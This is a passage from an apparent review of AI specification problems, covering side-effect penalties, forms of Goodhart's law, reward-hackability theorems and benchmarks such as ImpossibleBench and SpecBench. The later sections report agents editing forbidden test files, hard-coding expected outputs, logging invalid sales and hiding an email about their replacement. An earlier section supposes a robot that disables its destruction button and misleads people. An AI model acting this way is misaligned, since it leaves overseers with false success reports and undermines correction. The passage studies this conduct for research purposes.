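Stepwise inaction avoids both faults. The person would have eaten the sushi whether or not the agent took its latest step, and once the vase is off the belt, it stays off in the baseline too. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a step later, and by the time it breaks, it is on the belt in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare how the world would continue with and without the agent's latest step if the agent did nothing from then on.

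Penalising side effects by comparing an action with doing nothing still requires a definition of "nothing". In one example, an agent is driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The agent therefore gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but the designer would have to choose a suitable one for every kind of task.

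### Preserving what the agent can still reach

The penalty also needs a measure of deviation. One option is how hard it would be to return to the baseline state s′. If R(s; x) is the agent's best chance of ever getting from state s to state x, this measure is 1 − R(s; s′). It hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline cannot be reached, so breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred.

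*Relative reachability*, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, counts all the states that the agent has made harder to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. A discounted version also counts delay, so a state the agent can still reach, but only slowly, adds a little to the penalty.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each whole or broken, and nothing else can vary. The room has eight possible states. If the agent breaks one vase, it can never again reach the four states in which that vase is whole.

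| Vases broken | Cost of losing the baseline | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 |

The penalty now rises with the damage, but breaking the first vase adds more to it than breaking the other two together. With a hundred vases, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth only about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine has little reason to be careful with the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from people. This could correct the problem, but it again requires information about what people value.

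Exact calculation is also impractical outside small worlds. Twenty variables with two values each give about a million states and a trillion pairs of states to check.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed a more general measure in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer chooses a set 𝓡 of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each function r, V_r(s) is the most reward of that kind the agent could still earn from state s. The measure is the average change:

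d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) · Σᵣ |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

For example, suppose there are three auxiliary rewards, each worth at most 1: one for a whole vase, one for a full kettle and one for an open window. Breaking the vase reduces the first from 1 to 0, so the penalty is 1/3. If the robot finds the key to a locked window, the penalty is also 1/3, because the absolute value counts gains as well as losses.

Counting gains can make the agent safer. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the run before it reached its goal. Under the inaction baseline, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty disabled the switch if the penalty counted only losses, but left it alone if the penalty counted gains too. But useful work often gives an agent new abilities, as with the key to the window, and counting gains discourages that work too.

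The auxiliary rewards can even be random. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner reports that agents in simple worlds avoided side effects when they preserved their ability to earn randomly generated rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* reports similar success with just one such reward in a more complex simulation. A plausible reason is that breaking or blocking things changes an agent's ability to earn many different rewards, so almost any one of them can be used to detect some of the damage.

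When Krakovna and colleagues combined relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, both penalties avoided all the faults they were tested for in the grid worlds. But for each penalty and each world, the researchers tried eight values of β and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true standard, which the agent could not see. The tests therefore show only that a good β existed, and a designer who has forgotten the vase has no such standard for choosing it.

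*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method: it has no principled way to set this weight, its auxiliary values take too much computation, and it offers no guarantees. The paper's method allows other scoring functions in place of those values and adjusts the weight while the agent operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But this adjustment presumably requires someone to recognise an undesirable outcome after it has happened, which is too late for some outcomes.

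### Preserving what people can do

*Be Considerate* (2021) points out that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's *own* abilities. Suppose a robot locks the garage and keeps the only key. It can still reach every state it could reach before, so it receives almost no penalty, but the owner can no longer get to the car.

One alternative is to measure what people can still do. Earlier researchers used "empowerment", a measure from information theory of how strongly a person's actions influence later states. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, instead count the goals a person could attain. A goal is again a set of states, and the possible goals together must cover every state of the world model. For a person in state s and a possible goal g, C(s, g) is the discounted probability that the person would attain g if they tried. The person's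 power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C(s, g)^ζ

ζ must be greater than 1, and the paper's preferred value is 2. If the person can attain any of k goals with certainty and without delay, and no others, then I = log₂ k. For example, an owner who can get into any of four rooms has 2 bits of power. If the robot locks two of them, the owner has 1 bit left. If the robot reliably unlocks a door on request, most of the loss disappears, because C accounts for the robot's own behaviour. If each of the four locks opens on half of all attempts, the sum is 4 · 0.5² = 1 and the owner has 0 bits, the same as someone with a single reliable door.

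To combine several people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ·I_h(s))

with one term for each person h. A larger ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while one with 3 bits and one with 1 bit have a score of 0.68. The objective then combines these scores over future times and possible outcomes, and the robot favours actions that lead to a higher total without always choosing the highest.

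The robot in this model has no assigned task and no information about which goals people have. Heitzig and Potham want to find out whether such a robot would be useful as well as safe. They also describe using the measure as a limit, so that a robot could help with someone's task only in ways that do not reduce people's combined power in the long run.

The paper calculates how the robot would behave in several small cases and leaves experiments to later work. If a person gives a wrong command 10% of the time and delays matter little, the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys. It also offers fewer options if too many would lead the person to choose badly.

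Some of the predicted behaviour is less welcome. The robot usually lets people pause it, unless they would pause it too often or lose too much without its help. But it would probably disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about what others will do, if those beliefs helped them coordinate. Heitzig and Potham are not sure that these effects are undesirable, since the effects occur only when they raise people's power as the objective measures it. That reply is convincing only if the measure is right, and the measure depends on a model of how people behave and a list of possible goals.

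Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals can distort the result, because some kinds of goal come in many more variations than others. The wall of a thousand switches is an extreme example. If every combination of switches is a possible goal and the owner can set them all, the owner has 1,000 bits of power, ignoring delays. A robot that jams the freezer switch in the "off" position reduces this by 1 bit, and so does a robot that jams a switch connected to nothing.

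## When the test of success differs from the goal

Even if a goal lists every variable the designer cares about, a test of whether the agent has reached it can use only what is measured. In the driving task, the goal variable was the car's position, and the test used the observable position′. Belenchia also describes tasks in which the sensors cannot measure every variable. If they cannot measure the goal variable, the designer has to test something else.

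### Tampering, proxies and coverage

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot wants clean floors in all ten rooms of a house and rewards the robot for passing a test. Depending on the test, the robot may be able to pass while some floors are still dirty.

| Fault | Test | How the robot passes | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| tampering | a camera shows no dirt | it hangs a cloth over the lens | put the camera out of reach |
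| proxy | the robot has picked up 200 grams of dust this week | it empties its bag on the floor and picks up the same dust again | measure something closer to a clean floor |
| coverage | the kitchen is clean on Friday | it cleans only the kitchen, and only on Fridays | inspect rooms at random |

When the robot tampers with the camera, it changes the reading without changing the floor. With the proxy, the reading is accurate because the robot has picked up 200 grams of dust, but it can do that and still leave the floor dirty. The Friday inspection measures the right thing accurately, but only in one room on one day.

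Fixing one fault usually doesn't fix the others. More accurate scales would not stop the robot from recycling its dust. Random inspections help with coverage, but only partly. If the owner checks two of the ten rooms at random, they will catch a robot that has left one room dirty only 20% of the time, and a robot that has left three dirty 53% of the time.

Some cases can be described as either tampering or a poor proxy, depending on what the sensor is supposed to report. If it is supposed to report dirt, a robot that throws a rug over the dirt has falsified the reading, which is tampering. If it is supposed to report *visible* dirt, the reading is accurate, but visible dirt is a poor proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, treat tampering as a special case of optimising the wrong reward. They consider the usual distinction between the two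 imprecise because a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, as long as the state recorded its effects. The distinction is still useful to a designer deciding whether to protect the sensor or measure a different variable.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can cause this. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal G but can act only on a measure M.

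*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because M is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest M also selects for noise. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team that picks players by height alone gets tall players, but not necessarily the best ones. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same spread, a cleaning run that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because the shortfall can be predicted with Bayes' rule. But if all the scores are equally noisy, the correction makes the expected values accurate without changing which run is chosen, because it halves every score.

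In this example, a higher score still means a higher true value on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the result can be much worse if large errors are more common. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M.

Rare, large errors can spoil a selection. Suppose the true cleanliness of each run is spread evenly between 0 and 10. A sensor reports it exactly, except in one run in a thousand, when it fails and reads 100. The owner keeps the run with the highest reading.

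| Runs compared | Expected true cleanliness of the chosen run |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.05 |
| 100 | 9.43 |
| 1,000 | 6.83 |
| 10,000 | 5.00 |

Comparing 100 runs leads to a better choice than comparing 10, but an owner who compares 10,000 almost always picks a run with a failed sensor, and such a run is no better on average than one picked at random.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes M outside the range in which people observed its relation to G. Plates may be cleaner when people use more detergent within their usual range of 2 to 10 millilitres, but a robot that maximises detergent empties the bottle and leaves the plates covered in soap. The relation may have been an approximation that worked in the usual range, or a different rule may apply outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a wind gauge may read too low at speeds above those it was designed for. Extremal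 failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because data from the usual range may not reveal them.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the regulator's action breaks the link between M and G. A model of wind speeds may correctly identify a good place for windmills, but building many there slows the wind. As with the cloth over the camera, a teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure without affecting what the students have learned.

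*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be both better and longer, so a learned reward may favour length. Selecting answers by this reward then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper classes this as causal Goodhart, but Manheim and Garrabrant reserve that term for interventions. On their account, selecting among answers while ignoring a shared cause makes regressional or extremal failures worse.

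*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. An AI agent that receives a reward for M is in much the same position as the breeders, since it gains from anything that raises M, whether or not G rises too.

These categories overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant class a teacher who changes grades as a causal case if the teacher is the regulator, and as a different case if the teacher is an agent working under a regulator. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, because noise makes a high score misleading even if nobody has ever used the score for control.

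### When a proxy is hackable

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, while Skalse and colleagues ask exactly when improving a proxy could make things worse. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′)

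Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Two rewards are always unhackable if one is *trivial*, giving every policy the same return, or if they are *equivalent*, ranking all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a true value and a proxy value, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

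| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen alone |

Roughly speaking, a designer can safely leave details out of the reward if together they matter no more than any single detail the reward includes.

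The two cases are unhackable only if the robot never acts at random. In the first row, suppose the robot cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days, chosen at random. Its average proxy reward is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, every day, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1, so the same two rewards are now hackable.

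Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stationary policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one of them is trivial. A stationary policy chooses an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. Their theorem holds for any world with finitely many states and actions, whatever its dynamics.

The proof, like the algorithm of Abel and colleagues, relies on a policy's return being a sum of rewards weighted by discounted visit counts. An agent can change these counts in every direction that the dynamics allow by slightly adjusting its action probabilities. Suppose the true reward is y, the proxy is x + y, and the agent can vary x and y freely. If it raises x by 2 and lowers y by 1, the proxy rises by 1 and the true reward falls by 1. Such a step exists unless the two rewards increase in exactly the same direction,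 in which case they are equivalent.

The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that are close to optimal, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction.

### Three policies, and a fourth

If an agent has only finitely many policies, it can't make arbitrarily small changes, and there may be no switch from one policy to another that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose the owner's only sensor is in the hall, and the robot has three policies.

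| Policy | True reward per day | Hall sensor |
|---|---|---|
| A: clean the whole house | 3 | 1 |
| B: clean only the kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| C: stay on the charger | 0 | 0 |

The sensor gives the same reading for B and C, but a worse policy never scores higher on it than a better one. The two rewards are therefore unhackable, although neither is trivial and they are not equivalent.

If the robot can also use policy D, which tosses a coin each morning to choose between A and C, the rewards are hackable. D has an average true reward of 1.5 and an average sensor reading of 0.5, so switching from B to D raises the reading from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1.5.

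Randomness does not always have this effect. If the designer instead adds all random mixtures of B and C to the original three policies, every mixture has a sensor reading of 0 and is worse than A, so the rewards stay unhackable even though the set of policies is now infinite.

Skalse and colleagues also state that for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in their visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. Suppose the robot has only policies A, C and D, where D is an even mixture of A and C, so its return is halfway between theirs under any reward. A proxy that ranks A above C puts the three in the true order, and one that ranks C above A reverses it. A proxy that ties any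 two of them ties all three, so no proxy can tie some of the policies and still separate others.

The corrected theorem guarantees only that *some* such proxy exists, so the designer's own proxy may still be hackable, like the proxy that counts only the attic.

### What the theorem does not show

A hackable proxy does not always lead to a bad outcome. In the example with policies A to D, the proxy is hackable, but a robot that maximises the sensor reading chooses A, which is also the owner's favourite. The theorem shows only that *some* switch between policies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Whether training makes such a switch depends on the starting policy and the search method.

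The theorem also does not measure the size of the loss. The definition treats a fall of one millionth in the true reward the same as a disaster. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, even if the agent is very unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. They are more concerned about simple behaviour of this kind, because the agent may find it early in training. The designer may then come to trust the proxy before further optimisation lowers the true reward.

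Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Pan and others wrote flawed proxy rewards by hand for several environments. Optimising the proxy led to reward hacking in five of their nine settings. In some experiments, the proxy and true rewards both rose at first, then the true reward suddenly collapsed, so early success did not guarantee that the proxy was safe.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows how one might take the size of the loss into account. It concerns an agent that has the right reward but plans with a wrong model of the world's dynamics, which can also reverse the order of two policies. The paper proves a similar impossibility theorem for this case, then ignores reversals unless the two models disagree by more than ε each way. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no transition distribution is wrong by more than δ (measured as total variation distance), larger reversals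 are impossible as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½ · [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps. A policy's return at that horizon can be at most 11, so even when the model is almost right, the guarantee rules out only fairly large reversals.

Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the reward for a narrow task is almost certainly a hackable proxy for everything the person assigning it cares about, since that person usually cares about many other things too. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deployment. This advice is sensible even if hacking is rare, because the theorem gives no way to tell in advance which policies will be bad.

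### Proxies that correlate with the goal

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this definition of hackability too strict. It makes almost every realistic proxy hackable, and it does not distinguish a reasonable proxy that fails from a reward unrelated to the goal. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for some familiar kind of behaviour. In their traffic example, the designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed, which is sensible for the way people normally drive. But a system that maximises average speed uses its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

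Their definition therefore starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, so a mediocre result counts as hacking only if the designer would have done better to keep the base policy.

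The safeguard is to penalise the new policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy:

maximise J(π, proxy) − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

Here σ_proxy is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The divergence χ² is zero if the two policies visit every state and action equally often, and becomes very large if the new policy often does things the base policy hardly ever does. A stronger correlation makes the penalty smaller.

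Suppose a robot deals with one spill at a time, and the base policy copies people, who wipe up 49% of spills, leave 50% and throw a rug over 1%. The true reward is 1 for wiping up a spill and 0 otherwise. The sensor gives 1 for a wiped floor, 0 for a spill and 2 for a rug, because a new rug looks cleaner than an old floor. Since people rarely use rugs, the correlation between the sensor's reward and the true reward is still 0.92, and λ is about 0.20.

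| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward | χ² | Proxy minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| copy people | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 |
| always use a rug | 2.00 | 0 | 99 | 0.03 |
| always wipe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| wipe 92.3%, rug 7.7% | 1.08 | 0.92 | 1.33 | 0.85 |

Without the penalty, the robot always uses a rug. With it, the last policy is best, and its average true reward is nearly twice what copying people achieves. But the robot still hides almost eight times as many spills as people do, which would matter if hiding a spill did serious harm.

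Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward over the base policy:

true improvement ≥ σ_true / (r · σ_proxy) · (proxy improvement − λ · √χ²)

For the last policy in the table, this guarantees an improvement of at least 0.35, and the actual improvement is 0.43. The bound applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do. It also does not guarantee that a better policy exists, though the designer can always keep the base policy, for which both sides of the bound are zero.

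The researchers compared the method in several simulations with the kind of penalty developers commonly use when training language models on human feedback. That penalty limits how far the policy's *actions* depart from the base policy. The table gives the true reward, and higher is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Usual penalty on actions | New penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
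|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the insulin simulation, the proxy put too much weight on cost. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose gradually moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits detects this because it compares the states the policies reach as well as their actions. In the pandemic simulation, however, the new penalty achieved only about a ninth of the improvement possible from training on the true reward.

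The formula also requires the designer to know r, which depends on a true reward that nobody can measure directly. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights, and these results are for the weight that gave the highest true reward. Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight of their side-effect penalty in a similar way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that the new penalty worked over a wider range of weights than penalties on actions, so a designer who has to guess the weight is more likely to succeed with the new penalty.

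### A cleaning world with a known gap

In most real tasks, nobody knows how far the proxy is from the goal. Osei's study of the robot that covered dirt with rugs uses a small world where the difference can be counted exactly. The room is a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty, and each run lasts 40 steps. The sensor reading starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward is the number of times the robot delivers dirt to the bin.

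Before training any agents, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. One covered dirt whenever it found some, and the other took it to the bin. Their average sensor readings were almost the same (24.0 and 23.9), even though the first policy made no deliveries and the second averaged 3.6.

Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each square the robot covers, plus 1 if the robot is still carrying dirt at the end. In every run,

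rise in the sensor reading = deliveries + cost

Each piece of dirt that the robot covers, delivers or carries until the end adds 1 to both sides, and untouched dirt adds nothing. The cost therefore equals the gap between the proxy and the true objective. If a designer could cap the cost at K, then in every run, not only on average, the number of deliveries would be at least the rise in the reading minus K.

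The experiment did not use such a cap. It subtracted twice the cost from the training reward, which is a fixed penalty of the kind that constrained decision processes try to avoid. The final policies gave these results:

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| squares covered | 2 | 0 |
| deliveries, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| reported cost | 2 | 1 |

The penalised robot stopped covering dirt and delivered half of it. However, some of the figures are inconsistent. Given the rise from 20 to 23, the robot without the penalty should have a cost of 3, not 2. It may also have been carrying a piece of dirt that the cost did not include. The penalised robot covered nothing, so its cost of 1 means it ended the run still carrying dirt, although Osei writes that its policy was free of this behaviour. The penalty reduced the gap to 1 from either 2 or 3, depending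 on which figure is right.

The penalty also depended on information that designers often lack. Osei knew both ways to cheat the sensor and could detect each one. With a weight of 1 instead of 2, subtracting the penalty from the rise in the reading would leave exactly the number of deliveries, so the robot would in effect receive the true reward. A designer who could detect every rug could correct the sensor instead. The equality depends on the robot carrying only one piece of dirt at a time, and Osei trained and tested the robots on a single layout.

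The comparison between the two robots is not quite fair either. The penalised robot trained for 800 runs and the other for 500. Osei also describes giving the penalised robot 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, but mentions none for the other robot. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the robot without the penalty. This suggests that the penalty alone was not enough. Training one robot with only the penalty and another with only the demonstrations, for the same number of runs, would show how much each contributed.

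## What current AI agents do with flawed tasks

Osei could measure the gap between the proxy and the goal because it was built into the small room used in the study. Other researchers have built similar gaps into tasks for commercial AI agents, which are large language models that can run programs, edit files and send messages. Most of these tasks involve programming, where the usual measure of success is a suite of automated tests that the agent can read and run.

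### Instructions and tests that conflict

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave eight models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The tasks came from two standard benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short self-contained problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). They had a language model alter the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. In one problem, the agent has to count the numbers from 10 to 20 that are divisible by 3 and have as many even digits as odd ones. The correct count is 2 (12 and 18), but the altered test requires 3.

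In the *one-off* version, a single test checks for a wrong result. In the *conflicting* version, the suite contains both the correct test and a contradictory copy, which require two different results. The agents were instructed to leave the tests alone and to stop if they found a faulty one, so an agent that passes has broken the instructions. The cheating rate is the share of runs that pass.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and o3 49%. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on these tasks, they mostly edited the test files, although the instructions forbade this in capital letters. OpenAI's models also used less direct methods, such as code that checks for a tested input and returns the output needed to pass.

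The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often the models cheated on the short problems. When the prompt only told GPT-5 and o3 to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, both cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting tasks. When a longer prompt also told them to stop at a faulty test and not to shape their code to pass it, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. Wording mattered less on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

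Zhong and colleagues also changed what the agents could do:

- Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.
- Making the tests read-only preserved performance on ordinary tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but not from using other methods.
- An option to flag the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
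- Letting agents submit several times raised the average success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

The main weakness of the cheating rate is that it counts only successful cheating. A model that tries to fool the tests and fails gets the same score as one that stops and reports the problem. This may partly explain why more capable models generally had higher rates. The one-off version also allows an innocent explanation, because an agent might assume that the test reflects the user's latest wish and that the specification is out of date. That explanation does not work for the conflicting version, where no reading of the tests makes them consistent.

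### Gaming outside programming

Perhaps agents behave this way only because programming rewards passing tests. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, therefore used eight settings, five of which they class as non-coding.

| Setting | Behaviour that counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| customer service | sharing a rating link less often with angry customers than with friendly ones |
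| data entry | inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| email assistant | hiding an email that recommends a rival assistant |
| sales | logging an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| programming, easy and hard (two settings) | passing a test suite that contains a wrong test |
| multiple choice, score revealed | choosing a wrong answer because the grader rewards it |
| multiple choice, choice of action | choosing a harmful action because it earns a high reward |

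Some behaviours have to be measured against a comparison case. An assistant might ignore an email about a rival product because it looks like advertising, so the researchers also tested an email that recommended a different Slack assistant. They counted only how much more the assistant tended to hide the email about its own replacement than this one.

Every leading model tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. This ranking does not hold for every kind of task, since the closely related Claude Opus 4.1 cheated almost as often as GPT-5 on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

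To look for a cause, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The second model gamed the task more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 43% in non-coding settings and by 301%, or about fourfold, in coding settings. Much of this training uses mathematics and programming problems with automatic checks, so the models may have learned to satisfy the check.

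Greater competence could also explain part of the rise. The researchers note that the models without this training sometimes made too little progress in the more complicated settings to game them. The researchers also could not inspect how the commercial models were trained, so they cannot tell whether training rewarded similar tricks or taught a style of reasoning that makes such tricks easier to find.

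### Tests that the agent can see and tests that it cannot

An agent can also fail the intended task when an honest solution exists. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) sets 30 programming tasks, each with a reference solution that passes every test. The smallest, a parser for a data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests that check one feature at a time. Held-out tests then combine the features in ways the specification already requires. For a database, a visible test might check that the program can join two tables, while a held-out test might join them, group the rows and filter the groups in one query.

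The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

In about 2,000 runs, Zhao and colleagues tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most conditions, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests. The gap between visible and held-out scores was larger for larger programs, and its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation, so it is a poor predictor of the gap in a single run.

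In the most blatant case, Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It used an existing compiler to work out the expected outputs of the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

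Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together, like a database program that passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. SpecBench calls the whole gap between visible and held-out results reward hacking. That term is too strong for these cases, because an agent that tries and fails to write a working database also produces a gap. This probably explains why weaker models had larger gaps in SpecBench but generally lower cheating rates in ImpossibleBench, since they are worse at both combining features and exploiting tests.

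Adding visible tests for combinations of features cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task. Better test coverage helps when the agent can do the work but has no signal that it is needed. The compiler task was harder, and the agent struggled to satisfy the extra tests without breaking something else.

### Training on the visible reward

The studies so far tested finished models, so they cannot show what happens when a developer keeps training an agent on a flawed test. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) examines this by converting the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds from 2017, into text that language models can read. Some of these worlds have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designer wanted.

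In one world, a shortcut crosses a square that the agent should always avoid, but the visible reward includes a penalty for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. In another, a boat should go round a track, but it can earn reward by moving back and forth over a single arrow. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, the models scored close to the minimum, and there was no comparable gap between the two measures.

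| World and model size | Visible reward after training | Hidden score after training |
|---|---|---|
| absent supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| absent supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |
| boat race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |

Training therefore opened a gap between the two measures, but it did not make every agent worse at the intended task. In the supervisor world, the larger models ended far above their starting point on both measures. The paper describes the gap as narrower for the largest model, but in these rounded figures it is 15 points at both sizes. Extra capacity raised both scores without changing how often the agent took the forbidden shortcut.

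Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. The models quickly found a rewarding habit and never tried the intended behaviour. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory, finer feedback on individual steps and a bonus for varied output did not fix this. For the boat, another model's results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that even an agent that had tried both behaviours would have had little reason to prefer the laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without training on the task and earned a visible reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 for going back and forth.

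The untrained models in this study received the grid and a list of actions but no description of the goal, so it would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring it. Qwen3-235B-Instruct's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps, still well below the 48 that the Thinking model had reached without being told. The worlds are also tiny, and the budget ran out before the 14-billion-parameter models had finished training in the two worlds shown here.

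### How cheating changes a measurement

Developers can't tell how capable an agent is unless they know how often it cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test included over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

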